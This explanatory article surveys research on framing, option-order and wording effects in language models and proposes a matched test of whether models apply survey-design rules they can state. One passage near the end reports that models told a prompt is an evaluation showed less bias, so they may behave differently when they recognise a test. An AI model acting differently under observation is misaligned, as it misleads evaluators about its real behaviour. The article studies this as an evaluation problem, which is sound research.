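In a classic problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), an outbreak threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Most people prefer the certain programme. When the same programme is described as letting 400 people die for certain, more people prefer the gamble.

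Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models this problem and three similar ones about a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire. They worded each problem in terms of gains and losses, ran each version 30 times and randomised which option came first. The models answered without reasoning first. In some runs, they could read up to four cards with details about the two options, such as cost, timing and the worst case, before answering. The table shows how often each model chose the certain option without cards, the gap between the two wordings in percentage points, and the gap when the model could read four cards. Chandramouli and Gernand calculated the gaps before rounding.

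| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

Without cards, every model shifted a lot in the direction typical of people. Chandramouli and Gernand also surveyed 198 students. Those who read no more than one card before deciding chose the certain option 19 points less often in the loss problems than in the gain problems. But the students saw each topic in only one wording and always saw the gain problems first, so their 19-point gap can't be compared with the models' gaps.

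The experiment can't show whether the gaps were smaller with four cards because the models were less sensitive to wording or because of the cards' content. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, which gave a model that read them a new reason to choose the certain option whichever wording it had seen. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, which partly offset the framing.

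For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the statement that 400 people "will die for certain". Without the outbreak problem, their gaps were at most three points. The models may have recognised the textbook example, or the mention of death may have affected their answers. The two versions also aren't perfectly equivalent, because "200 people are saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. Someone who took it to mean "at least 200" could consistently prefer the certain option in that version only.

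Results from a single phrasing are unreliable. Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased their original problems twice, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording. Without cards, the size of the framing gap varied across phrasings by 7 points for the steadiest model and 50 for the least steady.

Models that reason before answering may be less affected. Chandramouli and Gernand report that Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models on risky choices and found that conversational models were sensitive to framing while reasoning models, in the configurations tested, were not. The six models in the table, which include Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off, fit the finding for conversational models. The difference between the two groups doesn't prove that reasoning is the cause, because developers also trained them differently. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and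 off would be more informative.

Framing also affects the advice models give. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested seven models on high-stakes questions in which the same probability appeared as a gain or as a loss. The kind of recommendation changed in about a third of the matched sets. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer rather than direct reversals.

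The largest framing study by number of models is harder to interpret. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine a vote by all living humans. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die unless enough others also choose B. One version of the question opens by saying that anyone who chooses A will survive. The other leaves this to be inferred and says that everyone will survive if more than half choose B. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second. B choices rose from 0 out of 60 to 60 out of 60 for the three Mistral models, but only from 25% to 35% for the three DeepSeek models.

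Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, and the versions do describe the same outcomes except in an exact tie. But the best choice depends on what other people will do. If every voter reads the version that mentions everyone surviving, more of them may choose B, which would make B safer. A person with settled and consistent views could therefore choose A in one version and B in the other. The 64.5-point difference shows that the models responded strongly to wording, but some of that response may have been reasonable. The gambles in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment don't have this problem because they involve no other voters.

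### Questions with a right answer

Some framing tests have a right answer. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) give the example of choosing between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, since 89% of patients survive, but the second is described more attractively. They tested 45 models on scenarios for eight cognitive biases, including framing, and counted how often the answer matched the bias. The averages ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%, and larger models generally did better. On the framing scenarios, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 mini gave the biased answer about 74% of the time and its larger successor Phi-4 about 18%. These figures are error rates on single questions, so they don't show how often an answer would change if the same question were reworded.

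Several studies in 2026 reordered the options given to decision models and measured how often the answers changed. These models pick from a list of options in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning, and companies use them for jobs such as routing support tickets and moderating content. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) compared four of them with three ordinary language models on classifying rows of data (blood donors, for example), checking claims against tables and spotting anomalies. They measured each model's flip rate, the share of answers that changed between two versions of a question. As a baseline, they used the repeat rate, the share that changed when they sent the identical question again.

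Renaming or reordering the options changed 2–8% of the row classifications made by three of the decision models, Jev, Clef and Kev-27B, which was at most 5.5 points above their repeat rates. The same alterations changed 14–30% of the classifications made by two open-weight language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Clef and Kev-27B are both adapted from Qwen3.8-27B, so something in the adaptation made them steadier. For Clef, part of the explanation is simply that its software sorts the options before the model processes them.

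The fourth decision model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, was far less steady. Reversing the options changed 23% of its row classifications, 12% of its verdicts on claims and 22% of its decisions about anomalies. Chance can't explain these changes, because the model gave the same answer every time Zhang and colleagues repeated a question without reordering the options. Between 92% and 100% of the changed answers moved to the option that was now first. Changes were less common when the model was confident, but 14% of the classifications to which it had given a probability of at least 80% still flipped. OpenAI released this version in October 2026, so recent models can also have strong order effects.

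Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, ran a larger test using a benchmark of social stereotypes. Each item describes a situation involving two groups, such as rich and poor people, and asks which group did something. The options are the two groups and an answer such as "can't answer", which is correct whenever the description doesn't give enough information to tell. They asked every question twice, swapping the first two options the second time. The table gives the lowest and highest flip rates across 11 categories for some of the models.

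| Model | How it answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Von | Scores all options together, by a method that ignores order | 0.0% |
| Jev | Scores all options together | 0.1–2.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Reasons, then gives a letter | 2.5–6.4% |
| Clef | Scores all options together | 5.4–9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | Gives a letter | 18–27% |
| Laya | Scores all options together | 22.2–32.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | Reasons, then gives a letter | 40.2–67.2% |
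| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Gives a letter | 38.3–72.6% |

When Mozo Quesada and colleagues repeated the test for ten of their thirteen configurations, only 0.52% of the answers changed. Even for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the least consistent configuration, at most 4.2% changed, so the order of the options must have caused almost all of its flips.

Reasoning made Qwen3.5-9B much less steady, the reverse of the pattern reported for risky choices. The results of Mozo Quesada and colleagues don't support their general conclusion that reasoning causes the instability of models without special training for decisions. gpt-oss-20B also reasons and was among the steadiest, while Qwen3.5-0.8B, which didn't reason, flipped about as often as Qwen3.5-9B did with reasoning. They also left both reasoning configurations out of the repeat runs, so some of Qwen3.5-9B's flips may be ordinary variation.

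Jev's low flip rate calls for similar caution. Jev chose the "can't answer" option for 99.5% of the ambiguous items, and a model that nearly always gives the same answer will rarely flip. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite an audit by Rafe and Das in which swapping "yes" and "no" changed about half of Jev's answers. But Zhang and colleagues found that its answers stayed steady when they reordered the options for classifying data, so its sensitivity seems to depend heavily on the question's format.

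Swapping two options labelled A and B changes both the position and the letter of each. To separate these effects, Mozo Quesada and colleagues took the items about rich and poor people and exchanged only the letters, keeping the options in place. Clef changed its choice on 7.5% of items, close to the 9.5% that flipped when the options swapped places. Clef was thus sensitive mostly to the letters, like the preference for "A" in 2023. Laya changed its choice on 8.7% of items when only the letters were exchanged and on 28.8% when the options swapped places, so position mattered more.

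An answer that stays the same when the order changes can also be wrong. In another test, models read two sentences and said whether the first was more stereotypical than the second, so swapping the sentences should have reversed the answer. Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" to almost every question in both orders, and Qwen3.5-0.8B answered "no". Averaged over the two orders, both models looked neutral about stereotypes, although their answers did not depend on the sentences.

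Overall accuracy can similarly hide order effects. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares in which rotating the options changed 37.4% of answers to knowledge questions but left total accuracy about the same. If about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, the score stays level even though individual users get different answers.

### Which effects have shrunk and which persist

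Comparisons between years are rough, because researchers changed their questions and methods as well as their models. The clearest improvement is that models less often choose one letter or position regardless of what the options say. In 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a marked preference for "A" in all 43 models they tested. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hotel choices depended mostly on the rooms, and three of the decision models that Zhang and colleagues tested rarely changed a classification when the option order changed. Small models haven't improved as much, as Qwen3.5-0.8B's constant answers show.

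Option order still affects the answers of some new models, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions, and the direction of the effect is no more predictable than before. Gain-loss framing still affects models that answer directly. Reasoning models may no longer be affected much, but the evidence here is one comparison of 20 models that covered only risky choices.

A model that is steady under one kind of change may not be steady under another. GPT-4o showed little preference for the first or second hotel room, but it chose the certain option 41 points less often when Chandramouli and Gernand described the outcomes as losses. Low flip rates on questions with a right answer therefore can't replace a test on opinion questions. The World Values Survey results come from 2024-generation models, and even the steadiest, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did not repeat its original answers on 31% of the questions when the options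 were reversed.

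## How can the gap be measured in one model?

Metheney and Yehle asked GPT-3.5 to review 262 survey questions, and Tjuatja and colleagues measured how its own answers shifted with wording. The two results can't be combined to measure the gap because the studies used different questions. GPT-3.5 flagged leading or biasing wording in only 6% of its reviews, so it might not have recognised "Wouldn't you agree that…" as a fault. If it didn't, a shift in its answer to that question would reflect not having learned the rule rather than failing to apply it.

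GPT-4o wrote double-barrelled questions in one study and shifted its risky choices in another, but these results are even harder to combine because the faults involve different rules. Many studies of bias, including that of Knipper and colleagues, measure only whether a model is susceptible to it. To establish a gap, a study has to score the same model on the same rules with the same questions.

### The closest existing tests

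Searches of preprints found no study that scores one model on both its knowledge of survey rules and how steady its answers stay when a question breaks them. They also found no equivalent study of cognitive biases, such as one that asks a model what anchoring is (being drawn towards an irrelevant number) and then tests whether it anchors. Journals may have published such studies. Several studies compare a model's knowledge with its behaviour on other subjects.

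*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether models revise their conclusions when they should. It gave the models general rules about invented things with names such as "Kitylu", asked whether a conclusion followed, and then added facts one at a time. In one set of conversations, the models were asked after each fact whether the conclusion still held and whether the fact had strengthened it, weakened it or made no difference. In cases where GPT-5-mini had accepted the conclusion and the new fact defeated it, the model correctly said that the fact weakened the conclusion 95.4% of the time, but gave the right answer about whether the conclusion still held only 20.3% of the time. In at least 75% of these cases, it correctly identified the effect of the fact but still kept its old answer or gave another wrong one.

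Part of this gap may come from the word "weakened". In ordinary use, evidence can weaken a conclusion without overturning it, so the two answers are not always inconsistent. Question order also mattered. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the fact first, Gemma-4-31B's correct labels fell from 97% to 26%, while Gemma-4-E4B's rose from 0% to 35%. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the original 0% to a failure with the vocabulary of the answers. Asking about knowledge and behaviour in one conversation therefore partly measures how the first answer affects the second.

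Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added irrelevant facts, a stray number or a friend's wrong answer to 500 school-level maths problems. For example, they added "A sign nearby displayed the number 72" to a problem whose answer is 71. They scored each response on whether the model got a problem wrong that it had solved without the addition, and on whether it flagged the addition in its written reasoning. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 made such errors about equally often, in 19 and 18 of 1,500 trials, but GPT-4o flagged the addition in 13% of trials and Claude in 75%.

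Their figures also give a rough check on whether each model resisted the added material more often when it flagged it. Claude went wrong in about 0.9% of the trials where it flagged the material and 2.1% of those where it didn't. GPT-4o did the reverse, going wrong in about 2.1% of the trials where it flagged the material and 1.1% of the others. There were too few errors for either difference to mean much. A test of the gap needs questions that shift answers often enough to produce a usable number of failures.

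*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) offers a better way to match the questions. It uses direct questions ("Is it true that…?") to test whether a model can correctly answer a question about a political fact, and loaded questions about the same fact ("Does X know that…?") to test whether the model corrects a false assumption. A model that fails only the loaded question had the relevant information but didn't apply it. The same design would work for rules of question wording.

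Even when the questions are matched, comparing only averages can hide the gap. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested whether models could describe the right strategy in a game about where competing sellers should locate, and whether they followed it. Under one type of prompt, GPT-5-mini described the right strategy in 25.9% of cases and followed it equally often, and the paper concludes that the gap had closed. But its table still gives a gap of 14.8% for that prompt. The figures would fit 27 cases in which the model both described and followed the right strategy in three, only described it in four, and only followed it in another four. The last two groups would cancel out in the averages.

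### Setting up a matched test

The test needs a set of, say, 200 question pairs for each rule. Each pair has a sound question and a version that differs only in breaking that rule. The number of answer options should be similar across rules, because order effects grow as options are added. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), the flip rate rose from 0.3% to 10.3% in one comparison as the lists got longer, even with a method that reduces order effects. Each request should go in a new conversation, so that explaining a rule can't influence the model's next answer.

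To score whether the model can state a rule, the tester asks an open question that doesn't give the rule away, such as "How should a pollster arrange the answer options, and why?" A correct answer must give both the advice and the reason for it. The tester should ask the question in several wordings, since the wording could affect the answer.

To score diagnosing, the tester shows the model one version of a question at a time and asks whether it has a fault and which words cause it. The tester asks for the words because a model may detect a fault without being able to locate it. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of cognitive biases triggered by news articles, found that models were much better at detecting that an article contained a bias than at locating the trigger. They also overused labels with obvious cues. Given ten examples, they reported negativity bias in 39 articles on average, when only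 23 contained it. A fair score for diagnosing is the share of faulty questions in which the model finds the right words, minus the share of sound questions that it flags as faulty.

To assess the model's writing, the tester gives it only the topic of each pair and asks for a survey question. Human coders who don't know which model wrote the draft then judge whether it follows the rule.

Option order needs special treatment in both tasks, because the fault lies in showing everyone the same order, not in either order itself. The model should therefore review a survey plan with a fixed order, and its own draft should include an instruction to rotate the options.

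To score resisting, the tester asks for the model's own answer to the sound version and the altered version, then repeats both.

### Subtracting the repeat rate

Subtracting the repeat rate from the flip rate gives the excess, an estimate of how many answers changed because of the alteration.

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 questions, then asks them again with the options reversed (all numbers here are invented). The model changes 36 answers, a flip rate of 18%. When the tester repeats the original questions unchanged, the model changes 8 answers, a repeat rate of 4%. The flip rate exceeds the repeat rate by 14 percentage points. If six of those 8 questions were also among the 36, the standard formula for paired proportions gives a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 19 points for the difference.

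The correction can make a large difference. The language model GPT-6 Luna changed 14% of its classifications when Zhang and colleagues presented the worked examples in a prompt differently, but it changed about as many when they sent the identical prompt again. The 14% is therefore little evidence that the model is sensitive to how the examples are presented. The correction makes no difference for GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which changed none of its classifications when the prompt was repeated.

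Repeating only the original version can still hide a shift. Suppose that a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability *p* in the original version and *q* in the altered one. If the answers are independent, the chance of a flip is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), and the chance of a change on repeating the original is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Subtracting gives

$$\text{excess}=(q-p)(1-2p)$$

If *p* is 0.5, this is zero whatever *q* is. An alteration could turn a coin toss into a certain "yes" without producing any excess. Repeating the altered version as well solves the problem, because subtracting the average of the two repeat rates gives

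$$\text{excess}=(p-q)^2$$

This is zero only if the alteration has no effect. In the invented example, the excess would stay at 14 points if the model's answer also changed on 8 of 200 repeats of the reversed version.

The tester should also record the direction of each change. If 29 of the 36 changed answers moved towards the new top of the list and 7 towards the bottom, the model has a primacy effect, since random variation would split them about evenly. For wording, Tjuatja and colleagues take the number of answers on one side under the leading wording and subtract the number on that side under the neutral wording. The sign of the result shows whether the model moved in the same direction as people do. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) points out that studies of bias don't always distinguish a model that moves in the opposite direction from people from one that doesn't move.

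Counting how often a model picks the first option is a weaker substitute. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three models chose the first option 77–79% of the time on survey questions, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. Some of that difference could reflect the content of the options listed first. Their score for independence from position also peaks when a model picks the first option half the time, so a model choosing it at the chance rate would score about a quarter below the maximum.

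Reversing the option order once misses many unstable answers. In *Maya a1*, two random orders exposed 56% of the unstable questions with five options and 48% of the unstable questions with twelve. Four orders exposed 92% and 82%. For tests with several orders, *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) defines a pairwise flip rate, which is the share of pairs of orders that give different answers. If a model answers A, A, A and B in four orders, three of the six pairs differ, so the rate is 50%.

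Testing each question in more orders doesn't replace testing more questions. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) based each flip rate on 120 comparisons, but these came from only 30 examples, each shown in four new orders. One unusual example could therefore affect up to four comparisons.

### A scorecard for ten rules

The tester should decide in advance how small the excess must be for the model to count as steady. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) registered a margin of 0.02 in probability before testing whether unrelated questions in the same request affected the answers of the decision model Jev. Without a margin, the tester could mistake a failure to detect a shift for evidence of resistance, when the test was simply too small to detect one.

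The scorecard below uses a margin of 5 percentage points. A model "shifts" on a rule if the whole 95% interval for the excess lies above that margin, and "resists" if the whole interval lies below that margin. All the results are invented, and the first row continues the example above.

| Rule | Alteration for the resisting test | Stating | Diagnosing | Writing | Resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
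| Vary the option order | Options reversed | Yes | 85% | 20% | Shifts (14) |
| Name no authority on one side | President's name added | Yes | 80% | 95% | Resists (2) |
| Avoid loaded words | "Assistance to the poor" becomes "welfare" | Yes | 70% | 75% | Shifts (11) |
| Give no one-sided information | Argument for one side added | Yes | 75% | 90% | Shifts (17) |
| Assume nothing unproven | Doubtful premise added | Yes | 60% | 85% | Shifts (10) |
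| Mention both sides | "Or oppose" removed | Yes | 65% | 90% | Resists (1) |
| Balance the scale | Extra favourable option added | Yes | 80% | 90% | Resists (2) |
| Offer "don't know" | Option removed | Yes | 55% | 45% | Unclear (4) |
| Avoid agree-or-disagree items | Choice of two statements becomes one to agree with | No | 30% | 50% | Shifts (12) |
| Ask one thing at a time | None suitable | Yes | 90% | 70% | Not scored |

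Some rules need their own way of counting changed answers. If the tester adds an extra favourable option, only a move between the favourable and unfavourable sides should count. If the tester removes "don't know", they should leave out questions the model first answered that way, because it has to change those answers. The rule against double-barrelled questions can't be tested by altering a question, because adding a second topic changes what the question asks.

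This leaves eight rules that the model stated correctly and that have a score for resisting. The agree-or-disagree rule doesn't count because the model couldn't state it. The model's answers shifted on four of the eight, or 50%. If the unclear result were also a shift, the share would be 63%. This calculation resembles the potemkin rate, which measures how often a model fails to use a concept it has defined correctly.

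Eight rules are too few for a precise percentage, so the tester should also compare individual questions. If the model identifies a question's premise as doubtful but changes its own answer when that premise is added, it has failed to apply that diagnosis. Comparing how often its answers change on questions whose faults it identified and on questions whose faults it missed would show whether it is less affected by faults it can identify.

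### What could distort the result

Famous questions are likely to be in a model's training data. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer made the bias-related errors that earlier studies had found on classic cognitive tests. The newer models may reason better or may have learned the answers.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) compared well-known puzzles with adapted versions. Jev answered all of them correctly every time, but the probability it gave to the right answer fell from 98% to 91% when a puzzle about a race became one about cycling. The probability rose slightly when another puzzle was adapted, so familiarity doesn't explain every change. Sadhu and colleagues avoided familiar material by using invented words, but most opinion questions need a real subject. For those, the tester can write new questions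 and include a few famous ones for comparison.

The answer format can also create a gap. A model explains rules in its own words but usually has to answer survey questions with a single letter, and it may handle one format better than the other. Studies also differ in how they handle invalid answers. Tjuatja and colleagues repeated each question until they got a valid answer, and dropped GPT-4 because it rarely gave one. Zhang and colleagues counted invalid answers as flips. When they rephrased their classification task as a yes-or-no question, half of Llama 3.3 70B's answers were invalid, so its flip rate would partly measure a formatting problem. The tester should report invalid answers separately and let the model answer some questions in a sentence, which coders can match to an option.

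A forced choice can also hide a shift in the probabilities behind it. In an adapted framing problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses, regardless of framing or option order, but its probabilities changed strongly with the framing. If a model reports probabilities, the tester should record them and allow for some noise when comparing them. In the test of Jev with the registered margin, three identical requests gave slightly different probabilities for 39.5% of the items.

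Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, affects both the flip rate and the repeat rate. A model that leans towards "yes" by 51 to 49 will nearly always answer "yes" at temperature zero, and a tiny shift towards "no" can reverse every answer. At temperature one, the same shift would change the share of "yes" answers by only a few points. Huang and colleagues used temperature zero, while Tjuatja and colleagues used one, so their results aren't directly comparable. To measure what users will experience, a tester should use the product's own temperature and collect many answers.

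Rewordings that change a question's meaning also threaten the measurement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) asked the same questions in five ways, including "do you agree" and "don't you agree", and notes that the negated form is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues could check their alterations by recovering the original table from each altered one. They also left out claims about the "first" row when they reordered the rows. Rewordings can't be checked mechanically like this, so human judges should read each pair and reject it if the rewording gives a good reason to answer differently.

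By that standard, the scorecard's rule on one-sided information is doubtful, because a new argument can be a good reason to change an answer. Without that rule, the model would fail to resist violations of three of seven rules, or 43%. A control version with typos would also help distinguish a specific weakness for leading questions from general instability.

Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The note reduced bias in almost all the models. A model that noticed a test of neutrality could therefore shift its answers less than it does in ordinary use, which would make the gap look too small. Keeping the two versions of a question in separate conversations makes the test harder to spot, and so does placing the questions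 inside ordinary tasks such as filling in a form. Rerunning some questions with an explicit note would show how much awareness of the test affects the model's answers.

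## Why do models that know the rule still shift, and what reduces the shift?

Reversing a list of options can change a model's answer even when the model can explain why pollsters vary the order. At least four explanations are possible, and they predict that different remedies should work.

The simplest explanation is that the model doesn't use the rule while it is answering. A question about how important family is in life isn't about survey design, so it gives the model no cue to consider option order. If that is the cause, a reminder should reduce the shift, and even a vague one should help with any rule the model can state.

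The model is also given only one version of the question. A reminder that order matters doesn't reveal what the model would have answered with the list reversed, or whether its answer has shifted. If this is the main obstacle, reminders should do little, while collecting answers to several versions should help a lot. But the lack of a comparison can only explain why a model fails to correct a shift that has some other cause.

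That other cause may be the way models process a list. A typical language model works through text in sequence, so it processes the second option in the light of the first, but not the first in the light of the second. Training can also teach it to expect the right answer in certain places. Suppose a user asks a model to choose between tea and coffee. Let *d* be the strength of its preference for tea on content alone, and *b* the advantage an option gets from being listed first. The model picks tea if *d* + *b* is positive when tea comes first, and if *d* − *b* is positive when tea comes second. Its answer therefore depends on the order only when

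$$|d| < b$$

Suppose a model scores tea *d* points above another drink and adds *b* points to whichever is listed first. If *d* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.5, the model picks whichever drink comes first. If *d* is 2 and *b* is still 0.5, it picks tea in either order. On this account, order should matter mainly when the options score nearly the same, and changing how the model processes the options should reduce the shift more than reminding it of the rule.

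Finally, the order or wording may carry real information. Surveys usually list answers from positive to negative, and *Stance Drift* (2026), a paper on how AI tools distort people's messages, follows that convention in its own questions. A reversed scale is slightly unusual, so a respondent could take it as a hint. Someone who names an expert in a question may also be passing on evidence. If this explains part of the shift, that part is reasonable, and it should shrink when the model gets better information or learns that the cue means nothing.

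### Warnings and self-critique

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, and these judges have biases like those of survey respondents. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reminders help. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B seven sets of 500 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. Each set was designed to trigger one bias, such as favouring the longer answer or the one that most people supposedly preferred.

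The models judged each set with standard instructions and again with a warning that named and described the bias. In a third condition, self-critique, a model judged the pair with the standard instructions, checked its judgment for the bias, and then decided again.

Two of the seven sets closely match rules of question wording. For the set on false authority, Yin and colleagues had another model add invented citations, such as a study "by Dr. Smith at MIT", to only the wrong answers. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the right answer. For the set on order, each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the score is the share of pairs on which it gave the same verdict both times.

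| Model | Test | Standard | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | False authority | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | False authority | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | False authority | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Order | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Order | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Order | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% |

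The warning raised every model's score on false authority by at least 11 points. This fits Yin and colleagues' suggestion that models already have knowledge about biases but don't use it by default. But the answer with the citation was always wrong, so a model that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. Adding pairs in which the right answer had a genuine citation would show whether the warning improved the models' judgment or just made them distrust citations.

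The warning made much less difference to the order scores. Opus became slightly less consistent, and the other two models became slightly more so. The fall for Opus was 1.8 points, or about nine pairs out of 500. It could easily be noise, because Opus's consistency after self-critique varied between 91.2% and 92.6% in three experiments with essentially the same design. The more reliable finding is that a warning moved the order scores by less than four points in either direction.

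A warning about authority identifies something in the text that the model can disregard, but a warning about order doesn't identify which answer deserves less trust. Either answer could be benefiting from its position, and the model doesn't have the verdict it would have given with the pair reversed. If the lack of a reversed version is the obstacle, the warning's weak effect on order bias is to be expected.

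Self-critique doesn't provide a second version either, since the model examines the same pair in the same order, yet it raised consistency by about four points for Opus and Gemma. Perhaps looking again led them to rely more on the content of the answers, which would reduce the effect of order without any comparison between versions. Yin and colleagues didn't test what happens when a model reconsiders its verdict without being asked about bias, so a second look alone may have raised consistency as much as the critique did.

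Across seven biases and three models, self-critique raised 20 of the 21 scores. Warnings raised 13, left one unchanged and lowered seven, none by more than two points.

The warning corrected 62 of the 106 pairs that Opus had misjudged on false authority, while self-critique corrected only 28. In a typical failure, Opus correctly wrote in its critique that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still concluded that its original judgment was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. This counts against the idea that a model only needs to recall what it knows to judge correctly.

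When a critique asked Opus about "any systematic bias", its consistency on order reached 93.2%, compared with 92.6% when the critique named the bias. The general critique helped less with false authority, where it produced a gain of 2.0 points compared with 5.6 for the specific one, and with answer length, where the gains were 0.8 and 4.6 points. Yin and colleagues' claim that a general critique is nearly as effective as a specific one therefore holds for order but not for these two biases.

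### Reminders on other tasks

CogBias, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tested anti-bias instructions on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. In its results, the "biased" condition uses the plain prompt and the "neutral" condition adds the instruction, so a positive difference means the instruction helped.

The largest gain was on survey questions, where the score for independence from position rose by 40.5 points. Some of that gain could have appeared even if the models had ignored the instruction, because the condition with the instruction also shuffled the options, while the plain one kept them in a fixed order. In one example, the fixed list about future living standards starts with "Get better". A model that always chose that answer, wherever it appeared, would choose the first option every time in the fixed list, but not after shuffling.

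A fairer test asked models to compare two answers. An instruction told them that the order was random and irrelevant and should not influence their choice. Without the instruction, between 30% and 66% of each model's choices depended on the order. With it, the average score for independence from position fell by 0.9 points, so reminding the models of the rule had almost no effect.

For questions about judgment and decisions, the instruction was to think carefully and rely only on objective facts. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.3% on framing questions but fell from 42.8% to 21.8% on questions about trading a reward now against a larger one later. Accuracy here is the share of answers that matched the model's answer without the biasing detail. The fall doesn't prove that the models became more biased, because the instruction could have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the bias.

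A shorter prompt can also bring out relevant knowledge. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, the title question after it had answered other questions. One of these was a medical question about which person was most at risk of a disorder of the "Glianorex", an organ that earlier researchers had invented to test whether models recognise gaps in their knowledge. The question was leading because it presupposed that the disorder exists. ChatGPT chose one of the people described, although "I don't know or cannot answer" was an option. When asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that the disorder appeared to be fictional.

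Hills ran each of his examples more than ten times and got similar responses, including from three other companies' models. The examples show that a model can have the knowledge to challenge a premise and not use it until someone asks. Hills reported no rates and chose cases in which the first answer was flawed, so we can't tell from his examples how often the prompt improves answers. A model might express the same doubts about a correct answer. Measuring the benefit would require using the prompt after both right and wrong answers, then counting how many of each the model changed.

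Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, compared training a model to reduce bias with instructing it to do so. They took five methods that psychologists use to reduce people's prejudice, such as imagining someone who doesn't fit a stereotype, and turned each into a three-step procedure. Training a model on worked examples improved its results on tests of social stereotypes only modestly. Telling it to apply a procedure to its own first answer worked much better, with or without the training. The study tested stereotypes rather than question wording, but the result suggests that learning a procedure doesn't ensure that a model will use it without being told to.

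### Near-ties and the rest of the list

If position only decides between options that the model rates almost equally, reordering a list should mostly change the answers the model is unsure of. Testing this requires a measure of certainty that order can't affect. *Consider, Then Choose* measures certainty by showing the model each option alone and asking whether it is the right answer. Its main test used Qwen3-8B on lists of 20 options, such as the possible reasons for a bank customer's message.

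Shuffling the list changed more than a third of the answers when the model's top option had less than 80% of the probability under this scoring, but only 7% when it had at least 99.9%. In at least 90% of the changes, the old answer, the new answer or both were among the model's top three options. The model's uncertainty also helps explain why long lists are less stable. As the list grew from two options to 20, the share of questions on which the model was unsure rose from 7% to 24%.

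A user wouldn't see this uncertainty in the model's ordinary answers. When the model chose from the full list, its average confidence stayed between 93% and 99.5%, whether or not it was sure about the options when judging them one by one. High confidence in a listed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model would give the same answer if the options were reordered.

The formula with a fixed advantage *b* doesn't explain all of the shift. In a follow-up test, the researchers shuffled only the 17 less likely options and left the top three in their places, with the same letters. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, about as many as the 14.0% that changed when they shuffled only the top three. Gemma 4 12B showed the same pattern. The order of the unlikely options therefore affected the choice among the likely ones, and a preference for particular positions or letters can't account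 for this because the likely options hadn't moved.

The evidence on near-ties also comes from questions with right answers. Tjuatja and colleagues tested models on opinion questions in 2023 and found that they were not easier to sway where their answers varied most. Those models were older, and most of the alterations changed the wording rather than the order. Still, near-ties may explain order effects in classification better than wording effects on opinions.

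### Correcting, retraining and averaging

Liu, Go and colleagues compared eight remedies for order effects in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*. They first tested ten existing decision models. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the share of questions a model got right in every order tried was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than its average accuracy. For OpenAI's decision model, this drop grew from 2.2% with four options to 55.8% with 151 on one set of customer requests.

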